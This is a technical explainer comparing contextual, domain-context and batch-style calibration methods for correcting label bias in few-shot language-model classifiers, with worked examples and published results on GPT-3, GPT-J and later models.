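# Correcting label bias in few-shot language-model classifiers: contextual, domain-context and batch calibration compared

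## How a prompted model classifies text, and why its label scores lean

A large language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next in a text. To use the model as a classifier, the user writes a prompt with a few labelled examples followed by the text to classify, then takes the label to which the model assigns the highest probability. This does not change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The method is called few-shot classification and is one use of in-context learning.

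Such a classifier's label scores often lean towards one class regardless of the text, a problem researchers call label bias. Since 2021, several groups have published correction methods, known as calibration, that estimate the lean as one number per class and remove it before choosing the label. The main methods estimate the lean from different inputs: a text with no content, random words from the task's own texts, or a batch of real texts.

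### From prompt to label

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) named the main biases and proposed the first of these corrections. It splits a prompt into a format, a set of examples and their order. The format is a template with slots. For film reviews, it might be "Review:" followed by a slot for the text, then "Answer:" followed by a slot for the label. The user fills in the template once for each example, then once more for the new text, leaving the last answer slot empty.

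The model now gives a probability to every token that could fill that slot. Some of the probability goes to "Positive", some to "Negative", and some to words that name no class at all. The classifier looks only at the label names, the words that stand for the classes, and usually rescales their probabilities so that they sum to one. Then it picks the largest. In the notation of Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, with x for the text, C for the rest of the prompt and y for a label name, the rule is:

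predicted label = the y with the largest p(y | x, C)

The user chooses the template, the label names, the examples and the order of the examples before classifying any text. These choices all affect p(y | x, C), and the classification rule does not separate their effect from that of the text.

### How unstable GPT-3 was

Zhao and colleagues measured how much these choices mattered in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Their main test was SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, with half the test sentences in each class. They drew ten sets of four examples and ran the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on every possible order of each set. Reordering the same four examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. With two examples, accuracy was 88.5% when a negative review came before a positive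 one and 51.3% when the order was reversed.

Adding examples did not reliably help. Accuracy still varied widely between prompts with 16 examples, and on DBPedia, a task with 14 topics, mean accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. Using a larger model reduced the variation only on some tasks. Across five random prompts of four examples each, the standard deviation of accuracy on SST-2 was 10.2 points for the small model and 3.3 for the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. On AG News, which sorts news stories into four topics, the full model's standard deviation was still 10.9 points.

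These are old models, and the swings have since shrunk. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested open models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano on classification and on tasks with free-form answers. They ran ten example sets in ten orders each. Reordering the examples gave an average standard deviation of about 2.0 accuracy points, and replacing them gave about 2.3. These standard deviations aren't directly comparable with GPT-3's range of 54% to 93%, but ten orders with a standard deviation of 2 points would typically span about 6 points, compared with GPT-3's 39. The order of the examples still matters nearly as much as which examples the prompt contains.

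### Three sources of the lean

Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three biases.

**Majority label bias** is a tendency to predict the labels that occur most often in the prompt. When most of the four SST-2 examples had the same label, GPT-3 predicted that label more often than the other, although the test sentences were balanced. The bias also appeared on LAMA, where the model completes factual sentences. GPT-3 repeated one of the four example answers in 50.2% of its completions, although a repeat was correct for only 24.7% of the sentences. The bias also explains the surprising drop in accuracy from no example to one, since the model tended to repeat the class of the single example.

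*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) proposes that attention, the weight a language model gives each earlier position when computing its next token, makes frequent labels more probable. If every occurrence of a label in the prompt receives some weight, a label that occurs three times receives more in total than a label that occurs once, and its probability rises. In the paper's test, deleting an example with one label lowered total attention to that label and raised attention to the other. This is weak support for the mechanism because attention weights always sum to one, so removing some positions will usually raise the weight on the rest.

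The extreme case is a prompt in which every example has the same label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight examples, all from one class, and then tested them on texts of the other class. Accuracy on those texts was 12% or less in every model, against 51% to 86% with balanced examples. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, went from 86% to 0%. Milder imbalance may be less of a problem for stronger models: the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, gives smaller majority effects for larger and instruction-tuned versions on four-example SST-2 prompts. (Instruction tuning is further training on following instructions.)

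The bias also appears in tasks not usually thought of as classification. For example, many evaluations now use a language model as a judge, which answers Yes or No to whether another model's output is acceptable. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) kept the outputs fixed and changed only the judge's four examples. With three Yes examples and one No, a Llama-3.1-8B judge accepted 86.0% of answers on one dataset where human annotators accepted 56.5%, and 83.0% against 63.5% on another. One Yes and three No examples had no matching effect, and the judge's acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 points of the human rate.

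Ahmad and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to a prior lean towards Yes, which a No-heavy prompt only cancels. That is hard to reconcile with their results for balanced prompts, where the judge accepted about as many answers as the humans did. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because they tested the 3:1 ratio with only one example set, which had a different mix of question types from the others. The direction seems more reliable, because when the prompt contained only one example, the judge again accepted more answers after a Yes example than after a No example.

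**Recency bias** is the tendency to predict labels that appear near the end of the prompt, and it is the reason that reordering the same examples changes the results. Two positive examples followed by two negative ones made GPT-3 heavily favour Negative. Recency could also outweigh the majority label. When three positive examples were followed by one negative, nearly 90% of the predictions were Negative. On LAMA, the answers from the four examples were overpredicted by 8.5, 8.3, 14.3 and 16.1 percentage points, in prompt order.

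**Common token bias** comes from the model's training text rather than the prompt. Some label names appear more often in that text, and Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 overpredicted them. DBPedia has the same number of texts in each of its 14 classes, yet GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 names, frequency on the web had a moderate correlation (0.67) with how often GPT-3 chose the name.

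Later evidence supports the view that the label names themselves carry a lean, but gives little support to word frequency as the cause. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested 20 pairs of label names on five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Three were diffusion models, which fill in masked text over several rounds rather than writing from left to right. Guo and Yuan studied cases of collapse, in which a model gave nearly the same answer to every text despite balanced examples. The model's lean without any examples matched the direction of collapse in 33 of 45 cases. Word frequency matched it in 7 of the 14 cases where one word was clearly more common, which is no better than chance.

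Guo and Yuan also found order effects that contradict majority and recency bias. When positive and negative examples alternate, starting and ending with a positive one, there is one extra positive example. Both biases therefore predict more positive answers, but several combinations of model and label pair gave fewer. Other arrangements were consistent with recency bias. With the labels "ancient" and "modern", all five models collapsed to "modern" when the "modern" examples came last as a block. The three biases are probably best treated as common tendencies. They aren't enough to predict a new prompt's lean, which is a good reason to measure it.

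Fei and colleagues sort the causes of label bias by source. Vanilla-label bias comes from the label names alone, as common token bias does. Context-label bias comes from the prompt and includes the majority and recency effects. They add domain-label bias, which comes from the typical vocabulary of the task's texts.

### One offset per label

Zhao and colleagues found that these different causes together typically shifted GPT-3's output in a simple way. For one SST-2 prompt, the model gave high Positive probabilities to good and bad reviews alike, so the usual 50% cutoff produced many false positives. The probabilities still ranked the reviews in roughly the right order, and moving the cutoff to 68% brought accuracy to 94% with the same prompt and model.

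The main corrections all rest on this observation. They compute a number b(y) for each label name, the offset, and change the rule to:

predicted label = the y with the largest log p(y | x, C) − b(y)

The offset depends on the prompt and the label but not on the text being classified. Papers often write the correction as a division instead of a subtraction. Fei and colleagues, for example, divide p(y | x, C) by q(y), an estimate of the probability that the model gives to y for reasons unrelated to the text. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Batch Calibration* that the two forms are equivalent. Since log(p/q) = log p − log q, dividing by q(y) subtracts an offset b(y) = log q(y) from the log probability. The logarithm is increasing, so the label with the largest quotient also has the largest difference.

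The logarithm is essential because subtracting q(y) from the raw probability can select a different label when there are three or more. Suppose the model gives three labels probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, and their estimated biases are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. Subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing the probabilities by the biases, which gives 1.375, 0.6 and 1.5, so the third label has the highest score. Subtracting the raw values gives 0.15, −0.20 and 0.05, so the first label has the highest score.

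With two classes the rule becomes simpler still. Define the log-odds of a text as

s(x) = log [ p(Positive | x, C) / p(Negative | x, C) ]

Zero means no preference, and a positive value favours Positive. The uncorrected classifier answers Positive when s(x) > 0. The corrected one does so when log p(Positive | x, C) − b(Positive) is larger than log p(Negative | x, C) − b(Negative), and rearranging gives

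s(x) > b(Positive) − b(Negative)

Only the difference between the two offsets matters, and it moves the threshold. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a threshold of 68% corresponds to log-odds of log(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75. If the model gives a review 60% Positive, the log-odds are about 0.41, so the uncorrected answer is Positive, but with a threshold of 0.75 it becomes Negative. Dividing the two probabilities by 0.68 and 0.32 gives the same result, since 0.60/0.68 is 0.88 for Positive and 0.40/0.32 is 1.25 for Negative.

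Guo and Yuan use this form to compare the methods. Each one predicts the positive label when the log-odds exceed a reference point, and the methods differ in where they get that point. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) points out that such a correction can work even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate, as long as most positive texts rank above most negative ones, because a good threshold then exists and only has to be found. But an offset can't change the ranking, so it can't separate classes that are thoroughly mixed along the log-odds scale.

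Calibration works in much the same way with more than two classes. Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, pick one class as a reference, take the log-odds of every other class against it, and show that the standard methods add a constant to each. These constants again set a threshold between any two labels. Adding the same amount to the scores of all n classes changes no prediction, so there are only n − 1 constants to estimate.

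### Measuring accuracy and balance

Accuracy, the share of texts that receive the right label, is the most common measure but a poor one for detecting label bias. A classifier that answers Positive to everything scores 50% on a balanced two-class test, which is what random guessing would be expected to score. Guo and Yuan warn that a collapsed classifier can therefore go unnoticed in use.

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The F1 score of a class is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Precision is the share of the texts assigned to the class that belong there, and recall is the share of the class's own texts that the classifier finds. Fei and colleagues and Gundem and colleagues both report macro-F1.

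Predicted shares are the proportions in which the classifier hands out the labels. Their counterpart is the class shares, the true proportions in the texts. Predicted shares show a lean directly, but they contain no information about whether any single answer is right. A few artificial classifiers show what each measure misses:

| Classifier | Class shares (Positive/Negative) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Predicted shares (Positive/Negative) |
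|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Positive | 50/50 | 50% | 0.33 | 100/0 |
| Coin toss | 50/50 | 50% | 0.50 | 50/50 |
| Every answer wrong | 50/50 | 0% | 0 | 50/50 |
| Always Positive | 90/10 | 90% | 0.47 | 100/0 |

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, argue for measuring the bias itself, and use two further quantities. The first measures how much accuracy varies across classes, and is the standard deviation of the per-class accuracies divided by overall accuracy. It is 0 when the classifier is equally accurate on every class, and 1 when it gives the same answer for every example in a balanced two-class test. The second is the distance between the model's average label probabilities and an even split. The probabilities are first averaged within each true class so that a common class does not distort the result.

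The two measures can disagree. A model that gives 55% to Yes and 45% to No on every text is only 0.05 away from an even split, yet it answers Yes every time. Reif and Schwartz ran ten models on 279 tasks. In the Llama-2 models, the spread across classes was 0.6 or more with zero or two examples, and around 0.9 in the versions without instruction tuning. With eight examples it fell to about 0.4, and further examples barely lowered it. Instruction tuning reduced the spread but often moved the average probabilities further from even. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning all reduce label bias, at least in its effect on the answers, but don't remove it.

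### Two meanings of "calibration"

In statistics and most of machine learning, calibration means how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) gives the example of a medical system that predicts a 70% chance of disease. The system is well calibrated if about 70% of patients given that prediction have the disease. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

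Zhao and colleagues used "calibrate" to mean removing a constant lean from a classifier's label scores, and later work on few-shot prompts uses the word the same way. They compared GPT-3 to a weighing scale that needs zeroing before use, and noted in a footnote that their goal was different from matching confidence to accuracy.

A classifier can have either kind of calibration without the other. On a balanced set of reviews, a classifier might give 99% to Positive on half the texts and 99% to Negative on the other half, and be right 80% of the time on each half. It has no lean to remove, but its confidence is 19 points too high. If 90% of the reviews in a collection are positive, a classifier that gives every review a 90% probability of being positive has exactly the right confidence, but it never answers Negative.

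## Contextual calibration: reading the bias from a text with no content

Zhao and colleagues proposed contextual calibration (CC), which corrects a prompted classifier using its output on a text with no content. The user replaces the text to classify with "N/A", leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, and reads the label probabilities. "N/A" contains no evidence for any class, so Zhao and colleagues hold that every label should get the same probability and that any difference is bias.

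"Calibrate Before Use" gives the example of a prompt with two labelled inputs, "Subpar acting." (Negative) and "Beautiful film." (Positive). When the third input was "N/A", GPT-3 assigned Positive a probability of 61.8%. The paper calls this error contextual because the figure is specific to this prompt.

### From the reading to the correction

Zhao and colleagues start from a standard way of adjusting a classifier's probabilities:

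q = softmax(Wp + b)

Here p is the list of label probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, W is a matrix of weights, and b is a list of constants to add (a different quantity from the offset b(y)). The softmax function turns the results into probabilities without changing their order. Normally one fits W and b to labelled data, but a few-shot user has little or none to spare. Zhao and colleagues instead choose the values that make a content-free text come out even:

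1. Keep the template, the examples and their order.
2. Fill the text slot with "N/A", then with the word "MASK" in square brackets, then with nothing, and read the label probabilities each time.
3. Average the three readings. Call the result p_cf.
4. Set W to the inverse of the diagonal matrix of p_cf. This matrix has 1/p_cf(y) on the diagonal for each label y, and zeros elsewhere. Set b to zero.
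5. For each real text, compute Wp and choose the label with the largest value.

Multiplying by W just divides each label's probability by its average probability on the placeholders. The offset is therefore b(y) = log p_cf(y).

If the correction uses only the 61.8% Positive reading from "N/A", the weights are 1/0.618 = 1.62 for Positive and 1/0.382 = 2.62 for Negative. If the model then gives a review 58% Positive, the uncorrected answer is Positive. After the correction, Positive scores 0.58 × 1.62 = 0.94 and Negative scores 0.42 × 2.62 = 1.10, so the answer is Negative. "N/A" itself scores 1 on both labels, which is the intended tie. In log-odds, the correction raises the threshold for Positive from 0 to 0.48, and the review reaches only 0.32.

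An alternative is to leave the probabilities unweighted and set b to −p_cf, which subtracts the placeholder's reading instead of dividing by it. Zhao and colleagues found that subtraction worked better for free-form answers and division worked better for classification. With two classes whose probabilities sum to one, the two methods give the same answers, because both choose Positive exactly when its probability for the input exceeds its probability for the placeholder. Zhou and colleagues describe the difference geometrically. On a plot of one label's probability against the other's, division rotates the boundary between the classes around the origin, while subtraction shifts it sideways. Both boundaries pass through the placeholder's point, so they separate probabilities that sum to one in the same way.

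Restricting W to its diagonal keeps the correction to one number per label. A full matrix would grow with the square of the number of outputs. This mattered because Zhao and colleagues also corrected free-form answers, where p covers GPT-3's whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. For those answers they corrected only the first token, since it largely determined the rest.

### What it did for GPT-3

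Zhao and colleagues tested CC on GPT-3 and the older GPT-2. Their classification datasets were SST-2, AG News, DBPedia, TREC, CB and RTE. TREC sorts questions into six types, while CB and RTE ask whether one passage implies another, with three possible answers in CB and two in RTE. For each dataset they fixed the template and drew five random sets of examples without balancing the labels. The corrected and uncorrected classifiers used the same sets. Prompts had zero, one, four or eight examples, and they stopped at eight because longer prompts cost too much to run through OpenAI's interface.

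Selected results follow, as mean accuracy in percent with the standard deviation across example sets. Prompts with no examples have no standard deviation.

| Task | GPT-3 size | Examples | Uncorrected | With CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 175B | 4 | 61.0 ± 10.9 | 85.9 ± 1.3 |
| DBPedia | 175B | 0 | 22.0 | 59.7 |
| DBPedia | 2.7B | 1 | 25.9 ± 4.4 | 61.6 ± 2.9 |
| TREC | 175B | 8 | 45.6 ± 4.0 | 66.9 ± 6.5 |
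| SST-2 | 2.7B | 8 | 54.0 ± 4.3 | 82.0 ± 5.5 |
| SST-2 | 175B | 8 | 95.6 ± 1.0 | 95.3 ± 0.7 |
| CB | 2.7B | 1 | 33.8 ± 16.6 | 33.0 ± 7.3 |
| RTE | 175B | 8 | 66.2 ± 5.8 | 65.5 ± 2.5 |

Zhao and colleagues published 48 such comparisons for classification with GPT-3. CC raised accuracy in 43 of them, left it unchanged in one, and lowered it in four, never by more than 0.8 points. (They give 30.0 points as the largest gain, but their DBPedia result with no examples is a gain of 37.7.) On AG News with no examples, the corrected 2.7B model was 19.3 points more accurate than the uncorrected 175B model.

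The average gain was 12.9 points for the small model and 9.6 for the large one. Much of that difference comes from SST-2, where the large model was already above 93% with a single example and had little room to improve. On CB with one example, the small model did about as well as guessing among three answers, both before and after the correction. The correction made its accuracy vary less between example sets but did not raise the average. The 0.8-point drop means little because the test sets were probably small. The commands for repeating the GPT-2 runs in *few shot learning*, the code released with the paper, cap each test set at 300 texts, and at that size the standard error of one accuracy figure can reach 2.9 points.

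CC was less successful at removing the unexpected loss of accuracy when a prompt goes from zero examples to one. Zhao and colleagues report that it removed the loss in three cases out of four, but their published figures for the 2.7B model are less favourable. Uncorrected accuracy fell on four tasks, and CC reversed the fall only on DBPedia. It reduced the fall from 11.7 points to 3.6 on AG News and from 6.7 to 2.0 on TREC, but increased it from 10.8 to 17.0 on CB.

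CC raised GPT-2's accuracy on most tasks and nearly doubled it on TREC with four examples, from 23.1% to 44.2%. But its clearest failures were also with GPT-2. With no examples, CC lowered accuracy on CB from 44.6% to 17.9%, far below guessing, and on DBPedia from 64.3% to 58.3%. It also lowered accuracy on RTE with zero examples and with one. CB and RTE both involve classifying pairs of texts, and later work found placeholders unreliable for such tasks.

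Zhao and colleagues also tested 15 prompt templates on SST-2. Contextual calibration raised the average and worst accuracy and narrowed the spread. They concluded that the method reduces but doesn't eliminate the need to search for a good prompt.

CC seems to help less as prompts include more examples, at least in larger models. For the 175B model, the average gain fell from 16.6 points with no examples to 5.9 with eight, but the small model showed no such decline. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) notes that the gains in Zhao and colleagues' results were already insignificant with 16 examples. The same paper applied CC to prompts with many more examples, on models of 40 to 70 billion parameters, and found that it generally made little difference.

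This evidence all comes from models from 2019 and 2020. Later results are mixed. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) found that one Llama model gained about 7 to 12 points on yes-or-no tasks but lost about 10 to 14 on four-choice exam questions. Guo and Yuan tested CC on 45 collapsed cases, and it restored balance in only 16.

### How close the reading came to the best constant

CC can fail because the placeholder gives the wrong constants or because no set of constants is good enough. To separate these causes on AG News with the 175B model, Zhao and colleagues used the labelled validation set to find the diagonal W with the highest accuracy, which they call the oracle, and compared it with the W from the placeholders. CC came surprisingly close to the oracle without using any labels.

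This result is impressive, but it comes only from AG News, which favours the method. Zhao and colleagues chose their three placeholders because that combination did best on AG News, then used it for every other task. The oracle comparison therefore doesn't show how well the placeholders reveal the bias on a task that wasn't used to choose them.

Abbas, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing In-context Learning via Linear Probe Calibration*, provide a rough check by keeping the formula softmax(Wp + b) but learning W and b from 1 to 300 labelled texts. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had an average accuracy over seven tasks of 43.1% uncorrected, 50.5% with CC and 64.6% with the learned values. The differences were much smaller for Llama-2 13B with eight examples, which averaged 79.4%, 79.9% and 81.2% respectively.

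On Llama-2 13B, CC lowered accuracy on AG News at every number of examples tested, by 0.9 to 3.2 points. The learned correction beat CC by 3.3 to 13.4 points. Some of that advantage may come from the learned correction's greater freedom, because Abbas and colleagues didn't restrict W to one number per class and tuned the fitting for each experiment. But a poor estimate of the bias is the most likely reason CC did worse than no correction, since leaving the scores alone is also a choice of constants. The placeholders that gave nearly the best constants for GPT-3 on AG News evidently gave poor ones for Llama-2 13B.

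### Dividing by the label's own probability

In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) arrived at a similar correction while working on a different problem, multiple-choice questions whose answers are phrases. A language model spreads its probability over every string that could come next, so "whirlpool bath" loses probability to "bathtub" even when "bathtub" isn't one of the options. Answers that have common synonyms or use rare words therefore score too low.

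Their remedy is to ask how much more likely the question makes the answer. This is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between question x and answer y:

PMI(x, y) = log [ P(y | x) / P(y) ]

They found that the model's estimates of P(y) with no context at all varied wildly, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not learn to produce such estimates. So they replaced P(y) with the probability of the answer after a short phrase typical of the task, usually the end of the prompt:

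score(y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y | domain phrase)

For example, the model has to complete "The bar closed because" with either "it was crowded" or "it was 3am". GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher probability, though "it was 3am" is the better answer. Dividing each completion's probability by its probability after the word "because" alone reversed the ranking. In place of "because", the phrase was "[The quote] has a tone that is" for SST-2 and "topic:" for AG News.

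Holtzman and colleagues' correction is again an offset, equal to the log-probability of the label after the phrase. The main difference from CC is that they remove the text instead of replacing it with a placeholder. Their score also works when every question has its own answers, because the correction is computed separately for each answer string. They say it directly addresses common token bias. They designed it mainly for prompts with no examples, where majority and recency bias can't arise.

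Holtzman and colleagues tested the score on 16 test sets with GPT-2 and GPT-3. It was best or joint best on 62.5% of them for the 175B model, and on up to 87% for smaller models. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, it raised the 175B model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%. It also beat contextual calibration in 13 of 15 comparisons across five classification datasets and three models.

That last result is weaker than it looks, because Holtzman and colleagues took the CC figures from Zhao and colleagues, who had used different templates. On AG News with the 2.7B model, the PMI score reached 67.9%, against 63.2% for CC. But Holtzman and colleagues' template gave 69.0% with no correction, compared with 44.7% for Zhao and colleagues' template. The better template explains the whole lead, and the PMI correction slightly reduced it.

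The score also did badly on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, where it lowered the 175B model's accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the right answers there are often stock phrases, which have a high probability even without the question. An offset removes any prior preference, including one that favors the right answer.

The method remains in use for some tasks. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) compared four ways of scoring answer phrases on 15 models for *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models. PMI worked best for all 15 models on OpenBookQA and for two thirds of them on the harder ARC Challenge questions, but for none on ARC Easy. The standard uses PMI for OpenBookQA, ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA.

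### Costs and assumptions

CC needs no training and no additional texts, labelled or unlabelled. It adds only three model calls for each prompt and one division per label for each text, so classifying 300 texts with one prompt takes 303 calls instead of 300. Any change to the prompt requires measuring the bias again. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026), for instance, listed the labels in their normal order and in reverse, and each order needed its own "N/A" call.

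The method does need the label probabilities, which many commercial models don't reveal. *LAMPO* (2024) lists this as one of CC's two main limitations.

CC also assumes that an unbiased model would score "N/A" equally on all labels. This is plausible for "positive" and "negative", but much less so when one of the labels is "neutral" or "non-offensive", because an empty text arguably belongs in that class. Suppose an unbiased model scores "N/A" as 50% neutral, 25% positive and 25% negative, and a lukewarm review as 40% neutral, 35% positive and 25% negative. CC divides the review's scores by those for "N/A", which gives 0.8, 1.4 and 1.0 and changes the correct answer, neutral, to positive.

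Equal class probabilities are also the right target only if the user has no reason to expect one class more often than another. CC further assumes that the model has the same bias on a placeholder as on real texts. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption often held well enough for GPT-3, but the model's output on the placeholder does not show when it fails.

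## Domain-context calibration: reading the bias from random words of the task

A placeholder such as "N/A" contains none of the words in the real texts, so it can't reveal a bias those words cause. Fei and colleagues give the example of a model that labels patients "sick" or "healthy" from medical descriptions. Most medical writing is about people with health problems, so its ordinary vocabulary probably appears with "sick" more often than with "healthy" in the model's training text. The model may then favour "sick" for every patient, and dividing by its output on "N/A" would not correct this.

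Domain-context calibration (DC) fills the text slot with random words from the task's own texts. In random order the words mean almost nothing, but they come from the same vocabulary as the texts the model will classify. Holtzman and colleagues had also tried to account for the domain, but they used a short phrase such as "topic:", which leaves out that vocabulary.

### Three kinds of label bias

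A classifier should reproduce P(y | x), the probability that text x belongs to class y. A prompted model M instead gives P_M(y | x, C), where C is the rest of the prompt. Fei and colleagues sort label bias by which part of P_M(y | x, C) causes the difference between the two probabilities.

Vanilla-label bias, such as common token bias, comes from the label name y. Context-label bias, such as majority and recency bias, comes from the prompt C. Domain-label bias comes from the vocabulary shared by the task's input texts x. The model learned in training which words tend to occur with "sick" or "hate", so when a task's texts are full of such words, they shift every prediction in the same direction. This bias depends on the label names as well as the texts, so renaming the classes can change it.

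Fei and colleagues argue that CC deals only with the first two kinds of bias and DC with all three. But DC, like CC, measures only their combined effect and produces one offset per label.

### Measuring the pull of the vocabulary

To isolate domain-label bias, Fei and colleagues compare the model's label probabilities after two kinds of random text. One consists of random English words and the other of random words from the task, which they call in-domain words. Both have L words, the average length of the task's texts. The measure is half the summed absolute difference:

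bias = ½ Σ_y | P_M(y | English words) − P_M(y | in-domain words) |

Both readings use the same label names, so a general preference for one name should largely cancel out. The measure is 0 if the source of the words makes no difference, and 1 if it moves all the probability from one set of labels to another.

The clearest case is TweetEval-hate, a set of tweets that are either hateful towards immigrants or women, or not. Fei and colleagues named the classes "hate" and "neutral". After random English words, GPT-J had no preference, so the probabilities were about 0.5 and 0.5. After random words from the tweets, they were 0.95 for "hate" and 0.05 for "neutral". The bias is therefore

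½ × ( |0.5 − 0.95| + |0.5 − 0.05| ) = 0.45

With two labels, the result is simply the change in either label's probability. The film reviews of SST-2 showed no comparable shift.

Across 24 datasets, the bias was largest for detection tasks, such as finding hate speech or irony, and smallest for entailment tasks. It was mostly small for sentiment and topic tasks, but larger for those using financial statements or poems, which have unusual vocabularies. Mostly the same datasets had a large bias for GPT-J and for four sizes of GPT-3. On these datasets, GPT-J rarely did better than random guessing, and CC often made it worse.

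Reif and Schwartz point out that the measure can't show how much bias is left after DC, because DC uses the same kind of estimate for its correction. After DC, predictions on random in-domain words are roughly even across labels by construction, even if predictions on real texts still favor some labels.

### The algorithm

DC needs some unlabelled texts from the task but no labels beyond those in the prompt:

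1. Pool all the words of the unlabelled texts, keeping repeats so that common words stay common.
2. Work out the average length of the texts, L, in words.
3. Draw L words at random from the pool, put them where the text to classify would stand, and read the label probabilities.
4. Do this for 20 random strings and average the readings. Call the result P̄(y | C).
5. For each real text, choose the label with the largest P_M(y | x, C) / P̄(y | C).

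The offset is b(y) = log P̄(y | C). This is the same formula as for CC, and only the input used to estimate the bias differs. The correction does not use the random English words.

Suppose the average reading for TweetEval-hate is 0.95 for "hate" and 0.05 for "neutral", and the model gives a tweet a 0.90 probability of "hate". Dividing each probability by its average reading gives 0.90/0.95 = 0.95 for "hate" and 0.10/0.05 = 2.0 for "neutral", so the correction changes the answer from "hate" to "neutral". In log-odds, the correction raises the threshold for "hate" from 0 to 2.94, above the tweet's 2.20.

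Fei and colleagues varied the number of random strings and the number of unlabelled texts on four datasets, two with a small domain-label bias and two with a large one. Twenty strings were enough for a stable estimate, as was a pool of words from 50 texts. With 20 strings, classifying 300 texts with one prompt takes 320 model calls, compared with 303 for CC, so the extra computation is modest, though the random strings are longer than "N/A".

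### Results on GPT-J and GPT-3

Fei and colleagues tested DC on all 24 datasets with GPT-J and on 12 of them with the 175B version of GPT-3. Each prompt had eight randomly chosen examples and no instructions, and they ran each test with five draws of examples. They measured macro-F1, given here on a scale of 0 to 100.

For GPT-J, the average score over the 24 datasets was 48.9 with no correction, 50.1 with CC and 59.1 with DC. For GPT-3, the three averages were 56.7, 58.6 and 64.3. Fei and colleagues report average relative gains from DC of 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3, but the per-dataset scores for GPT-3 imply only about 13%. DC lowered the score on none of the GPT-J datasets and on only one of the 12 GPT-3 datasets, the entailment task CB.

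They also divided the datasets into three equal groups by domain-label bias. DC's advantage grew with the bias, and in the highest group it was the only method that clearly beat random guessing. This is what one would expect if DC works by removing the effect of the vocabulary. The averages for GPT-J by type of task suggest that something else also contributes:

| Type of task | Datasets | Uncorrected | CC | DC |
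|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment and topic | 10 | 64.0 | 67.5 | 72.2 |
| Entailment and similar | 4 | 31.8 | 35.2 | 43.0 |
| Detection | 10 | 40.6 | 38.8 | 52.4 |

Entailment tasks have the least domain-label bias, yet DC raised their average by about 11 points, almost as much as for detection tasks. DC's average on entailment was 8 points higher than CC's.

Fei and colleagues changed the three differences between CC and DC one at a time on GPT-J. A single random English word worked better than "N/A", which can itself be biased towards a label, and random English strings of length L worked better still. Switching from English to in-domain words brought another large improvement. So part of DC's advantage over CC comes from a better placeholder, which would help on any task, and only the gain from in-domain words depends on the task's vocabulary.

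That last step mattered most on TweetEval-hate. With CC, or with strings of random English words, however long, GPT-J still labelled most tweets "hate". With in-domain words, the predictions became more balanced and macro-F1 rose as the strings grew longer, because a few words don't represent the vocabulary of the whole collection.

### Three tweet datasets

Fei and colleagues looked more closely at three datasets with a large bias, which cover hate, irony and offensive language. All three come from a benchmark of seven tweet-classification tasks that Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2020) published as *TweetEval*. The table gives the average macro-F1 over the three:

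| Model | Examples | Uncorrected | CC | DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0 | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J | 8 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-J | 16 | 53.7 | 45.9 | 62.7 |
| GPT-3 | 0 | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3 | 8 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-3 | 16 | 48.0 | 49.8 | 63.1 |

CC greatly reduced performance when the prompt had no examples. Its macro-F1 was near 31 on two-class tasks, which usually means that almost every text gets the same label. Examples helped surprisingly little. GPT-J did best with none, both with DC and without any correction, and GPT-3 gained less than 2 points from 16 examples even with DC.

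DC's gains varied widely between datasets. With eight examples, it raised GPT-J's score by 28.4 points on hate, 8.9 on offensive language and 2.4 on irony. The irony gain is too small to mean much, since the uncorrected score had a standard deviation of 10.4 across draws of examples. However, GPT-3 gained 20.0 points on irony, so DC can improve scores on that dataset.

On hate, GPT-J's uncorrected score was 32.8. Labelling every tweet "hate" would score about 30, because 42% of the test tweets are hateful, so GPT-J was doing little more than repeating one label. DC raised its score to 61.2, higher than some classifiers trained on thousands of labelled tweets. For example, Barbieri and colleagues trained a version of the language model RoBERTa on 9,000 labelled tweets, and it scored 77.8 on the validation tweets but only 52.3 on the test tweets. They attribute the drop to the two sets being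 collected in different periods and covering different topics. DC probably had an advantage here because it took its random words from the test tweets.

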